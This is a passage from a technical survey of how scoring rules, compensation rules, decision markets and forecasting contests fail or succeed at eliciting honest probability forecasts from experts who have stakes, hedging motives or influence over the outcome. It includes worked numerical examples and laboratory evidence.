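The equation has the report on both sides, so it has to be solved numerically. With a = 0.01 and a belief of 0.6, she reports about 0.57 without the investment and about 0.40 with an investment of $100. With the investment, she therefore tells the principal that the event will probably not happen, although she believes that it probably will.

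She does this because the fee can serve as insurance. An honest report of 0.6 pays $84 if the event happens and $64 if it does not, so it pays her more when the investment has already made her better off. A report of 0.40 swaps the two amounts. This lowers her expected fee by $4, but she values the steadier total about $6 more than what honesty would have given her. An expert who owns shares in a project might talk it up if her forecast could move the share price. When it cannot, risk aversion pushes her to understate the project's chances, although a principal who hears about the shares may expect her to overstate them.

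The farmer loses her hay if it rains, so her K is negative and, if she is risk-averse, she overstates the chance of rain. An a of 0.01 would imply implausibly strong risk aversion for sums of $1,000, so suppose hers is 0.001. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.6 and has no hay, risk aversion over the $100 fee barely changes her report, which is 0.595. With $1,000 of hay in the field, she reports 0.79. An expert can therefore look almost perfectly honest on events that don't affect her and still misreport by a wide margin on one that does.

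With a $100 investment and a = 0.01, changing the size of the fee can't get her to report 0.6. A maximum fee of $1,000 moves her report from 0.40 to 0.48, because at that size she is mostly trying to reduce the variation in the fee itself. A maximum fee of $1 moves it to 0.36.

The result for the $1 fee contradicts the statistician Bruno de Finetti's old argument that the curvature of the expert's utility can be ignored as long as the payments are small, an assumption he called the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small payments are not enough once the analysis includes everything else that the expert owns. They also require her fortune apart from the fee to be independent of the event. A tiny fee makes her indifferent to the risk in the fee, but a dollar is still worth less to her if her investment has paid off.

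### Paying in chances of a prize

An old proposal avoids the effects of curvature in the expert's utility by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller trace the idea to Cedric Smith, who in 1961 pictured a diamond hidden in a large lump of beeswax. The expert is paid in wax, and twice as much wax means twice the chance of finding the diamond. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used lottery tickets similarly in 1979, and Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui (2013) gave the version for forecasts its usual name, the *binarized scoring rule*.

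In the quadratic version, the expert wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Because she can only win or not win, she wants the highest overall chance of winning, however cautious she is. That chance is her expected quadratic score divided by 100, and it is highest when r equals p. Experimenters can run the rule without showing her a formula by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, she wins when her report equals or exceeds at least one of the numbers. If it does not, she wins when her report is below at least one of them.

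This argument needs the prize to be worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, and an investment breaks that. With a = 0.01 and K = $100, winning the prize adds only 37 per cent as much to her utility when the investment has paid off as when it has not. The formula becomes

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp(−aK)

and the expert who believes 0.6 reports about 0.36, whatever the size of the prize. For her, the lottery payment is slightly worse than the ordinary fee. Her wish to steady the fee had been pulling her report towards one half, against the effect of the investment, and the lottery removes only that pull. The table gives her reports for other investments, with a negative figure for a loss she suffers if the event happens.

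| Investment K | Report under the quadratic fee | Report when paid in chances |
|---|---|---|
| −$100 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| $0 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| $50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| $100 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| $200 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Other remedies for curvature give the same 0.36. A method that Theo Offerman and colleagues developed in 2009 has the expert forecast events with known probabilities, such as rolls of dice, and uses the results to correct her other forecasts. This expert would report 0.57 for a dice roll with a known probability of 0.6. The correction turns her report of 0.40 on the event she has invested in into 0.36, because she has no stake in the dice and her forecasts of them can't reveal the effect of her investment. Even the likelier-side rule fails, because with the $100 investment she calls the event the likelier outcome only if her belief is above 0.73.

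In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Kadane and Winkler compare scoring rules with two other procedures. In the lottery procedure, the expert names the probability at which she would be indifferent between a lottery for a prize and receiving the same prize if the event happens. In the promissory-note procedure, she names her price for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. Kadane and Winkler assume that she maximises expected utility, and they say the *no-stakes condition* holds when she has no other interest in the event.

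| Expert | Lottery procedure | Scoring rule or promissory note |
|---|---|---|
| Values money linearly | Gives her belief | Gives her belief |
| Curved utility, no stake in the event | Gives her belief | Distorted, but less and less as payments shrink to zero |
| Curved utility and a stake in the event | Can be distorted | Can be distorted |

The 1988 paper reports particularly extreme results for an example with a market in equilibrium, and the formula above suggests how they can arise. Suppose anyone can buy or sell tickets for 50 cents that pay $1 if the event happens. An expert with a = 0.01 who puts the event's probability at 0.6 buys about 41 tickets, and one who puts it at 0.8 buys about 139. Each stops when, given the tickets she already holds, another is no longer worth 50 cents to her. Both then report 0.5 to the principal. At a price of 30 cents, both would report 0.3. The principal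 learns only the market price, which he could have looked up without paying either expert.

### When the principal cannot see the expert's wealth

If the principal knows both a and K, he can work backwards from the report to the belief. He could also promise her $100 if the event does not happen, so that she is equally well off whether or not it happens, and then reward the forecast with chances of winning a prize. Her best report would then be 0.6. Both remedies require him to know about her investment, which may be in her spouse's name or in a fund that nobody asked about.

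*The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (Karni and Safra, 1995) addresses this problem, which is easy to see with exponential utility. Suppose one expert believes 0.6 and holds the $100 investment, while another, equally risk-averse, believes 0.356 and holds nothing. The first expert's investment multiplies the value to her of any payment made if the event happens by exp(−1). Multiplying her odds of 1.5 by that factor gives 0.55, which equals the second expert's odds. The two will therefore make the same choice from any menu of bets on the event, whether the payments are in money or in lottery tickets, large or small. This is the identification problem again, but here we cannot distinguish the experts even by offering a contract with a completely different shape.

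This problem can be solved by assuming more about the expert. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, offer two kinds of procedure for an expert who maximises expected utility and whose wealth is random and hidden. The first assumes that her utility has an upper and a lower limit. A large enough gain then brings her close to the upper limit, and a large enough loss brings her close to the lower one, however much she has invested. The principal can therefore have her choose between a bet on the event and a bet with a known chance of winning, both with that gain and loss as the outcomes, and her investment will barely affect her choice. Exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so this procedure would not work on the expert above. It also requires sums that few principals could pay or collect.

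The second kind of procedure first infers what the expert owns from her choices among other bets, then elicits her probabilities. Her choices reveal her wealth only if her appetite for risk changes with it, which doesn't happen under exponential utility. Both procedures also require her to choose consistently over a long series of choices, some of them between nearly identical gambles.

A related difficulty arises when the event affects how useful money is to the forecaster, even if it doesn't affect her wealth. A patient who forecasts whether her own operation will succeed may have much more use for money if it succeeds than if it fails, or the reverse. In the odds formula, this has the same effect as a stake. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, presents an experimental design for such cases, again for people who satisfy the axioms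 of expected utility.

### What people do in the laboratory

All of these results describe an expert who calculates correctly. The evidence on how real people respond comes mostly from students forecasting events whose probabilities the experimenter already knows.

In early experiments, the lottery version, which pays in chances of winning a prize, did better than the quadratic rule. Hossain and Okui found this by having each participant forecast under both rules. Since most researchers use only one rule per participant, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the comparison with different people under each rule, and the results held. The lottery version soon became the preferred method in experimental economics.

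A payment rule can do better than the quadratic fee and still not get people to report what they believe. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance, so an honest answer only required repeating the number. The prize was $8, and each session had ten rounds. All participants read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but groups differed in what else they were shown. One group saw the exact chances of winning attached to each possible report. A second group also had a calculator that combined these into one overall chance. A third saw no numbers about the incentives.

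| What participants saw | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% | Reports moved towards 50% when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Chances of winning and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

People who could see the incentives were about twice as likely to give a false report as people who could not, and their false reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In theory, risk aversion can't explain this, because the rule is meant to work at any level of risk aversion. In the data, a separate measure of each participant's attitude to risk did not predict who misreported. What people saw on the screen is a better explanation. If someone is told that the chance of red is 80 per cent and reports 70 instead, her chance of winning falls from 96 to 91 per cent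 if the urn is red and rises from 36 to 51 per cent if it is blue. This lowers her overall chance by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents, but it looks attractive because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Several participants said afterwards that they stayed at or near 50 because it guaranteed a 75 per cent chance of the prize.

A fourth group saw the chances only as feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. This fits the claim that learning about the incentives causes false reports. It is weaker evidence that reports are pulled towards the middle, because when the true chance was not 50 per cent, 27.5 per cent of this group's late reports moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7 per cent towards 50.

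These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men's greater confidence about their ranking had helped to explain why more of them entered a tournament. The original finding replicated when participants saw no numbers about the incentives. Among participants who did see the numbers, the gender gap in reported confidence disappeared, although men still entered more often than women.

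Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the Pittsburgh data for a replication report and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This checks the original analysis, not whether other people would behave the same way. A replication registered for October 2025 again varies at random what participants learn about the rule, and adds tasks in which they choose directly among the lotteries. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) tested a different mechanism, in which a random draw decides whether the participant keeps a bet on the event or swaps it for a lottery with known odds. Revealing the incentives raised the number of false reports there too, which she attributes to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

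Healy and Kagel disagree. They compared the binarized rule with a list of simple choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds, and they read the messages participants exchanged. On easy questions, very few people misreported under either method, which they describe as very different from the Pittsburgh result. On hard questions, people gave wrong answers because they were confused, and the messages showed very little sign of anyone trying to manipulate the rule. When they reran the Pittsburgh design, the results depended on the screen layout. Most of their participants told the truth even under a rule that did not reward honesty.

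Neither side finds that people work out the best report and give it, and both find that hiding the numbers does not reduce honesty on easy questions. Similarly, an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that the complex rules did not always produce better data than simply asking, according to 190researchblog's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* But unlike a student forecasting urns, an expert with a financial stake in the event has a reason to lie, and she has time to learn what the contract rewards. A principal who hides the payment formula would be relying on her not to ask for it.

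Fewer experiments give participants a separate stake in the event they forecast. The most common kind is a game that pays people both for how they play and for forecasting what their partner will do. Someone who trusts her partner with money can insure herself by forecasting that the partner will betray her. Blanco and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments: Is there a hedging problem?*, found that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was prominent. Many participants hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, used theory and an experiment to study the effects of larger payments, a financial stake in the event, and the chance to hedge with a separate decision. They found complex distortions in the reported beliefs and doubted that proper scoring rules can recover people's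 true beliefs in such settings.

Laboratory researchers can remove the motive to hedge by paying at random for either the game or the forecast, but never both, so that neither payment can insure against a loss on the other. A principal cannot do this with an investment the expert already owns, because the investment pays out whether or not he pays her for the forecast.

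## Stakes in the decision, and forecasts that change the outcome

A principal can do little about an investment that the expert already owns. A kickback is easier to deal with, because it depends on the principal's own decision, and he can charge the expert for it. Suppose the mayor in Boutilier's example hires the banquet hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.5, and the hall's owner pays the forecaster $4 if the mayor hires it.

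Raising her report from her true belief p to 0.5 costs the forecaster 100(0.5 − p)² in expected fee. This is less than $4 if p is between 0.3 and 0.5, so she reports 0.5 in that range and is honest otherwise. The mayor then hires the hall on many weekends when rain is unlikely. As in the approval example, if he knew about the $4, he could get the decisions he wants by raising his threshold, here to 0.7, but he could not infer her exact belief from a report of 0.7.

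### Charging the expert for the decision

The mayor can keep the threshold at 0.5 and still get honest reports if he pays the quadratic fee and deducts $4 whenever he hires the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's total is the quadratic fee whichever venue he chooses, and her best report is her belief. Boutilier calls a payment of this kind a *compensation rule*. Its general form is

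payment = proper score for the report and outcome − expert's stake in the decision taken

The stake may also depend on the outcome. If the owner pays $10 only when it rains, because guests stuck indoors drink more, the mayor deducts $10 only when he has hired the hall and it rains.

Boutilier proves that every compensation rule under which honesty is a best report has this form. Under any such rule, the expert's total payoff is her payment plus her stake. Honest reporting maximises her expected total payoff whatever she believes, so the total payoff is a proper scoring rule, and subtracting the stake from it gives the formula for the payment. Honesty is the only best report exactly when that scoring rule is strictly proper.

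The proper score need not depend on the expert's interests, but Boutilier starts with a rule that does. The principal pays her the difference between what she would have gained from her preferred decision and what she gains from his actual one. In the example, she gets $4 whatever she reports, from the mayor if he chooses the park and from the owner if he chooses the hall. She therefore has no reason to lie, but no reason to tell the truth either. Adding even a small quadratic fee would make honesty strictly best.

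### Getting the expert to take part

A deduction can leave the expert owing money, though not on average under the ordinary quadratic fee, which is worth at least $75 to an honest forecaster. But suppose the mayor thinks $75 is too much to pay for a report of 0.5 and takes a flat $75 off the fee. An honest forecaster then expects a fee of 100(p − 0.5)², which is $1 at a belief of 0.6. At that belief the mayor hires the hall and deducts $4, so she expects to owe him $3. Boutilier's *weak participation* condition requires that an honest expert never expects to pay the principal. Here it fails for beliefs from 0.5 up to 0.7.

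If her belief is 0.4, the mayor chooses the park and she expects $1 from him, which satisfies the weak condition. She may still refuse to give a forecast if she thinks he will hire the hall without one, since she would then get $4. *Strong participation* requires that an honest expert's expected total, including her stake, is at least what she would get from any decision the principal might take without her. This condition fails for beliefs between 0.3 and 0.7. Paying her another $4 whatever she reports satisfies both conditions.

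On the graph of expected payments, weak participation means the convex curve behind the proper score never falls below the expert's expected stake in the decision that an honest report leads to. Strong participation means the curve never falls below her expected stake in any decision. The principal needs to count only decisions he might really take, but if the expert's interests directly oppose his, he may still have to offer as much as the largest difference between her stakes in two decisions.

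Boutilier concludes that a principal should look for experts who share his interests, who have little stake in the decision, or whom he can order to give a forecast. In the published version (2012), Boutilier argues that organisations often meet these conditions, because employees' incentives are reasonably well aligned with their employer's and he expects outside consultants to have little stake in particular decisions. That seems optimistic about consultants, who may hope the decision will bring them more work.

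### When the mayor gets the kickback wrong

The deduction works only if the mayor knows that the kickback is $4. The table shows what happens if he deducts some other amount.

| Deduction for hiring the hall | Beliefs the forecaster misreports | Her report at those beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.300 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $1 | 0.327 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $3 | 0.400 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $4 | None | – |
| $5 | 0.5 to 0.600 | Just below 0.5 |
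| $6 | 0.5 to 0.641 | Just below 0.5 |

If the mayor deducts $6, hiring the hall leaves her $2 worse off. She then keeps her report under the threshold, and he holds his ceremony in the park on weekends when she expects rain. Deducting the average of the possible kickbacks does not solve the problem. If the kickback is equally likely to be nothing or $8 and he deducts $4, a forecaster with no kickback understates beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7, and one with an $8 kickback overstates beliefs between 0.3 and 0.5. If he asks her for the figure and deducts whatever she declares, she has a reason to declare less.

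Boutilier shows that a principal who knows an expert's stakes only roughly can still limit how much she gains by misreporting. Suppose he knows her stake in each decision, for each outcome, to within δ dollars, and bases his deductions on estimates inside those ranges. She can then gain at most 2δ, because he might underestimate her stake in one decision by δ and overestimate her stake in another by δ. If he places every estimate at the same point in its range, such as the bottom or the middle, the limit falls to δ.

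The next step turns this limit on her gain into a limit on her lie. If the expected-fee curve has a second derivative of at least m everywhere, a lie of size d costs her at least md²/2. She will not give up more than δ in fees to gain δ, so

d ≤ √(2δ/m)

For the quadratic fee, m is 200. If the mayor knows that the hall is worth between $1 and $4 to the forecaster, δ is 3 and the largest possible lie is √0.03, or 0.173. The forecaster's lie can reach this limit in the example. When he deducts $1 and the kickback is really $4, she reports 0.5 even if her belief is as low as 0.327, which is 0.173 below the threshold. Boutilier also gives a tighter limit for curves on which the cost of a lie is proportional to its size. The quadratic curve doesn't have this property, and no convex curve has it at every belief, because such a curve would need a kink at every point.

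The mayor's loss depends on how much the venue matters to him. Suppose the park is worth $500 more to the town than the hall if the day is dry, and $500 less if it rains. At a belief of 0.327 that it will rain, wrongly hiring the hall costs the town $173 on average. At a belief just under 0.5, the mistake costs almost nothing because the two venues are almost equally good. The largest loss is the largest lie, 0.173, multiplied by $1,000, the amount by which the park's advantage over the hall falls as the probability of rain goes from 0 to 1. A $3 error about the kickback can therefore cost the town $173 on average.

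Since only lies that cross a threshold affect the decision, Boutilier suggests concentrating the penalties near it. In the ticket version of the quadratic fee, the mayor could do this by selling the same hundred $2 tickets but pricing them all between 80 cents and $1.20. The fee still ranges from nothing to $100, but lying near the threshold now costs the forecaster five times as much. A forecaster with an uncancelled $3 stake then misreports only if their belief is 0.423 or higher, and the town's largest loss falls from $173 to $77. But the mayor no longer learns exact probabilities below 0.4 or above 0.6, because reports within each of those ranges all pay the same.

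These limits are useful only if the mayor can put a range on the forecaster's stake. In the 2012 version, which replaces the mayor with a company's chief strategy officer, Boutilier argues that the decision maker nearly always can. The officer asks a division head how much demand there will be for a new product, and Boutilier says the officer would surely have some idea of what she gains if the company develops it. This is plausible for a division head whose budget the officer can see, but less plausible for a forecaster whose relative owns the hall, since the mayor may have no reason to suspect a kickback.

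### Keeping the threshold secret

The mayor might pay the ordinary fee without a deduction and refuse to say how high a forecast must be for him to hire the hall. This reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. Suppose the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that range, each percentage point she adds to her report raises her chance of getting the $4 by five percentage points, which is worth 20 cents. The promoter who paid her $20 times her report gave her the same incentive, so she again adds ten points, here to any belief from 0.35 to 0.5. If the real threshold is 0.5, the mayor wrongly hires the hall when her belief is between 0.4 and 0.5. If she had known the threshold, he would have done so for beliefs from 0.3 to 0.5. She would add only two points if she thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and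 1, but she can learn more about it each time she sees what he does with a forecast.

A mayor who uses a compensation rule can keep his threshold secret without weakening the rule. He announces the fee and promises to deduct the forecaster's stake in whatever decision he makes. Boutilier points out that the forecaster needs to know only which decision the mayor made, and he can tell her that after the event.

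Boutilier also suggests that, if the fee curve bends sharply enough, the mayor could restore honesty by choosing the venue partly at random, with the better one more likely. With the quadratic fee, this would reduce the exaggeration but not eliminate it. The expert's chance of the kickback would rise smoothly with her report, while a small exaggeration would barely lower her expected fee, so she would always exaggerate at least a little. The mayor would also sometimes have to accept the worse venue.

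### When nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out

The mayor can check a rain forecast whichever venue he chooses, but a company deciding between solar and wind energy will see only how the investment it chooses performs. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that this gives experts a reason to lie even if they have no stake in the decision.

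In their example, the company runs a *decision market*, an idea proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Experts take turns revising a public forecast of each investment's chance of profit. The company promises each expert the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced, so it pays only for improvements. It then chooses the investment with the better chance and cancels all payments for the other.

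Suppose the current forecast of making a profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not changed the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment. She expects to earn about $11 under the quadratic fee for correcting the solar forecast.

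Chen and colleagues credit this insight to Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that a principal who always takes the action that looks best cannot give an expert a strict reason to be honest about every action. If the expert is sure that the principal won't take an action, a false forecast about it does not lower her pay.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen. They also prove that the company can then make honesty strictly best by dividing each score by the probability with which it chose the action. Suppose it chooses the better-looking investment 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. If the expert is honest, she has a 1 per cent chance of receiving a hundred times the usual payment for her solar correction, so she still expects $11. If she lies about wind, the company will probably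 choose solar and she still expects $11 for the correction, but she also has a 1 per cent chance of paying a hundred times the usual penalty for her wind forecast, which costs her $16 on average.

Under this arrangement, the company deliberately makes what it believes is the worse investment one time in a hundred. When that investment is solar, the expert who corrected the forecast wins or loses about $3,333, which would give a risk-averse expert a strong reason to shade her report. The incentive also works only if she believes that the company will go through with the worse investment. Chen and colleagues find that a company consulting a single expert instead of a market can choose with certainty only after rare, exceptional forecasts.

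Their experts don't care which action the company takes. If they do, Boutilier finds that the principal would have to subsidise the market by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of experts, apparently even if they all have the same interests. But the 2012 paper cites a result by Hanson and Oprea that a trader who tries to manipulate a prediction market can make it more accurate, because the chance to profit from her errors attracts other traders.

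### Asking for a recommendation

Many principals would not want to choose the worse option even one time in a hundred. They can instead ask a single expert to recommend an action and then follow her advice. Chen and colleagues show that a principal who wants the highest expected value can get an honest recommendation this way without randomising. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what else the principal can get her to reveal.

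Paying her the quadratic fee for forecasting the outcome of the action she recommends would be a mistake, since it can reward her for recommending a worse action. Suppose project A has a 0.6 chance of success and project B has a 0.1 chance. If she forecasts honestly, she expects $76 from recommending A and $91 from recommending B, because B will probably fail and its outcome is therefore easier to predict.

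In the ticket version of the fee, the flat $100 for failure makes project B attractive, and removing it solves the problem. An expert who recommends a project with a chance p of success then expects to make 100p² on her tickets, which is $36 for A and $1 for B. She therefore recommends A and buys sixty tickets, from which the principal can infer that she puts its chance of success at 0.6. If he doesn't want her to owe him money when A fails, he can also pay her a flat amount that is the same whether the project succeeds or fails.

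Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every scheme that gets honest recommendations essentially gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's project, each of which pays in proportion to the value he gets from it. The price rises with the number she buys, and the same price list applies whichever action she recommends. Owning shares makes her want the best action, and the principal can infer the expected value of that action from the number she buys.

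The principal cannot get her to reveal anything else about the outcome. If the project can only succeed or fail, he loses nothing, because the expected value determines the probability of success. If it could also ruin the company, he can make the shares reflect how much he wants to avoid ruin, so that her recommendation accounts for it, but he can't make her strictly better off for stating the chance of ruin honestly. Any reward for getting that number right would also give her a reason to recommend a project whose chance of ruin is easy to predict.

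The same reasoning extends to several experts when each might know something that would change the decision. None of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails, so the principal must forbid them to bet against it by selling shares short. Ordinary markets rely on such bets to correct excessive optimism. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that a scheme with strict incentives must offer a positive expected reward even to an expert whose information turns out to be worthless.

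Shares don't protect the principal against kickbacks. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.5 chance, so the expert expects $36 from recommending A and $25 from recommending B. A $12 payment from B's supplier is enough to change her recommendation. If the principal knows about the payment, he can deduct it whenever he follows her advice to choose B, just as the mayor deducts the kickback for the hall.

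### Forecasts that change the event

In all of these examples, the expert affects the outcome only through the principal's decision. A public forecast can also affect it directly. Suppose people are more likely to buy tickets for a festival if they hear that it will probably sell out, so that its chance of selling out is

q = 0.3 + 0.5r

where r is the published forecast. A forecast of 0.6 is then self-consistent, because it leads to a chance of exactly 0.6. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a *fixed point* and use it as their standard of honesty.

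The quadratic fee does not lead the forecaster to report it. Her expected fee is

100[1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r²]

and putting 0.3 + 0.5r in place of q reduces this to $70 + $10r. She therefore does best to report 1.

| Report | Actual chance of selling out | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | $70 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $76 |
| 1 | 0.8 | $80 |

Her report of 1 is 20 percentage points too high, but it raises the actual chance from 0.6 to 0.8. That makes the event easier to predict, which is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses.

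The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. With q = 0.48 + 0.2r, the fixed point is still 0.6, but she now reports about 0.63 when the actual chance is about 0.61. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' general limit, the gap between the report and the actual chance for the quadratic fee is at most the forecast's influence times the report's distance from one half. Here that is 0.2 × 0.133, or 0.027, which is exactly the gap. For the festival, the limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2.

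Other forecasts make the event less likely, such as a warning that leads people to take precautions. If q = 0.9 − 0.5r, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the forecaster's best report is 0.575. By understating the danger, she makes people less careful and raises the actual chance to about 0.61.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic fee, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both worth $91, so even a forecaster who insisted on reporting a fixed point would have no financial reason to prefer 0.1, which makes a run much less likely. Her best-paid forecast is 1, which raises the chance of a run to about 0.95 and earns her about $94.60.

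Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, the only fixed point in some situations is not the best report. If a forecast's influence varies smoothly and at random, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common, although the setting was artificial.

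For a yes-or-no event, a principal who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can bring the best report as close to honesty as he likes by using an expected-payment curve that rises exponentially. With a curve proportional to e^(20p), the festival forecaster reports 0.65 when the actual chance is 0.625. But the payments under such a rule are extremely uneven. If the most she can lose is $100, for reporting 1 when the festival doesn't sell out, then a report of 0.65 wins her about 4 cents if it sells out and loses her about 6 cents if it doesn't. Almost any outside stake would outweigh those amounts. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that no scoring rule can bring every best report arbitrarily close to honesty.

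Rubi Hudson, one of that paper's authors, proposes a different remedy in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). The principal asks two experts and pays each one the difference between her score and the other's. Hudson's main concern is advice about decisions, where an expert gains by steering the principal towards predictable actions, but the idea also works for the festival. Suppose two forecasters know how the published forecast affects sales, and the newspaper publishes the average of their reports. The expected payment to the first, whose report is r, while the second reports s, is

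100[(0.6r − 0.5r²) − (0.6s − 0.5s²)]

This is highest when r is 0.6, whatever s is. Raising the published forecast makes the event easier for both forecasters to predict, so neither gains an advantage over the other by doing it. But if the festival's organisers paid both forecasters to exaggerate, the competition would not stop them.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider procedures in which nobody chooses a forecast for its effect on the outcome. They have in mind AI systems that only answer questions, which a developer might train to maximise a proper score. If the developer repeatedly retrains the system on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, each time treating those outcomes as given, its forecasts end up at or near fixed points. They find the same for prediction markets. These procedures make the forecast self-consistent, but they don't ensure that it is the fixed point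 with the smaller chance of a bank run.

### Questions that change the respondent's own choices

An expert may also directly control the event she forecasts, because it depends on her own work. Researchers create this situation when they ask people how likely their answer to a question is to be right and pay them for the accuracy of that estimate. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) study when such payments lead people to change the answer itself.

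Suppose a student gets $10 for answering a multiple-choice question correctly, plus the quadratic fee for forecasting whether her answer is right. She can rule out one of the four options and thinks the other three are equally likely. If she picks one of those three and reports 1/3, she expects about $3 for the answer and $78 for the forecast. If she picks the option she knows is wrong and reports 0, she gets $100 for certain. Paying at random for either the answer or the forecast prevents hedging, but it doesn't fix this problem. She still expects more money from answering wrongly on purpose.

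The researcher can avoid this with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. The student reports a probability r, and the researcher draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is no greater than r, the student wins a $100 prize if her answer is right. If z is greater than r, she wins the prize with probability z. An honest student whose answer has a chance q of being right expects 50(1 + q²) dollars, which is about $56 for a plausible answer and $50 for one she knows is wrong. As with the shares in a project, her expected payment rises with her chance of success, so she gives her best answer and an honest forecast.

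For some forecasts, no payment scheme can reward honesty without influencing what is being forecast. Pęski and Stewart consider a researcher who pays students for each correct answer on a test and also wants them to state honestly their chance of scoring above some cutoff. They show that any payment that gives students a strict reason to be honest about that chance also affects their answers on the test. In their example, a test asks the same four-option question four times. A student who wants the highest total score should give her best answer every time, but to be certain of scoring at least one point, she should give a different answer each time. A payment for her forecast that rises with her chance of scoring at least one point would encourage her to vary her answers.

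Other questions are always safe if the researcher pays for the answers in the right way. He can ask someone what payoff she expects from her choice, or how much she would pay to swap that choice for the one that turns out to be best. With the right scaling, the choice that maximises the payment for either answer is also the best choice in the original task. He can also ask how much she expects to improve between two halves of a test, but only if he pays little enough for this forecast compared with correct answers on the test. Otherwise she could profit by doing badly in the first half.

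Many published experiments have used payments that could distort behaviour in this way. In Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 study of gender and competition, participants did arithmetic in groups of four and earned a bonus for guessing their own rank. Someone who doubted that she could come first might have earned more by deliberately doing badly and guessing that she was last, though this does not mean anybody did so. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox (2009) in which paying people for their beliefs changed how they played a repeated game, perhaps because the questions made them think differently about it.

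The problem also arises outside the laboratory. A client might ask his broker how likely the portfolio she chooses is to return more than 5 per cent, and pay her for an accurate answer. Under the quadratic fee, she could choose a portfolio that is almost certain to miss the target and say so. The client could ask for the expected return instead, but to pay for the answer safely he would also need to know how the broker gains from the portfolio itself. Pęski and Stewart assume that the person asking can observe the choice, the outcome and the payoffs, as an experimenter usually can but a client often cannot.

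## Prizes, rankings and careers

A principal who wants forecasts from many people usually scores them all with a proper rule and gives a prize to whoever scores best, rather than paying each of them a quadratic fee. According to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, payments based on proper scores are rare outside experimental laboratories. A single prize is cheaper to administer and attracts more attention. Netflix once offered $1,000,000 for the algorithm that best predicted its users' film ratings, and Witkowski and colleagues doubt that small payments to every entrant would have attracted as much attention.

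The score in such a contest is still proper, but a better score benefits the forecaster only if it moves her past a rival. Suppose her belief is 0.6 and she expects her only rival to report 0.7. If she reports 0.6, she is closer to the outcome only when the event does not happen, so she wins with probability 0.4. If she reports 0.71, she is closer when the event happens, so she wins with probability 0.6. This exaggeration would lower her expected pay by $1.21 under the quadratic fee, but it raises her expected winnings by $20 in a contest for a $100 prize.

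A different strictly proper rule would not help, because every such rule gives the higher report the better score when the event happens and the worse score when it does not. The rival can also reason this way. If he believes 0.7 and expects her to report 0.71, he will report 0.72, and they can keep raising their reports until both report 1. They then tie whatever happens, so each has an even chance of the prize. Neither wants to lower their report, since the lower report would win only if the event did not happen, to which she assigns a probability of 0.4 and he assigns 0.3. The principal learns only that both think the event more likely than not.

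### Caring about both the score and the rank

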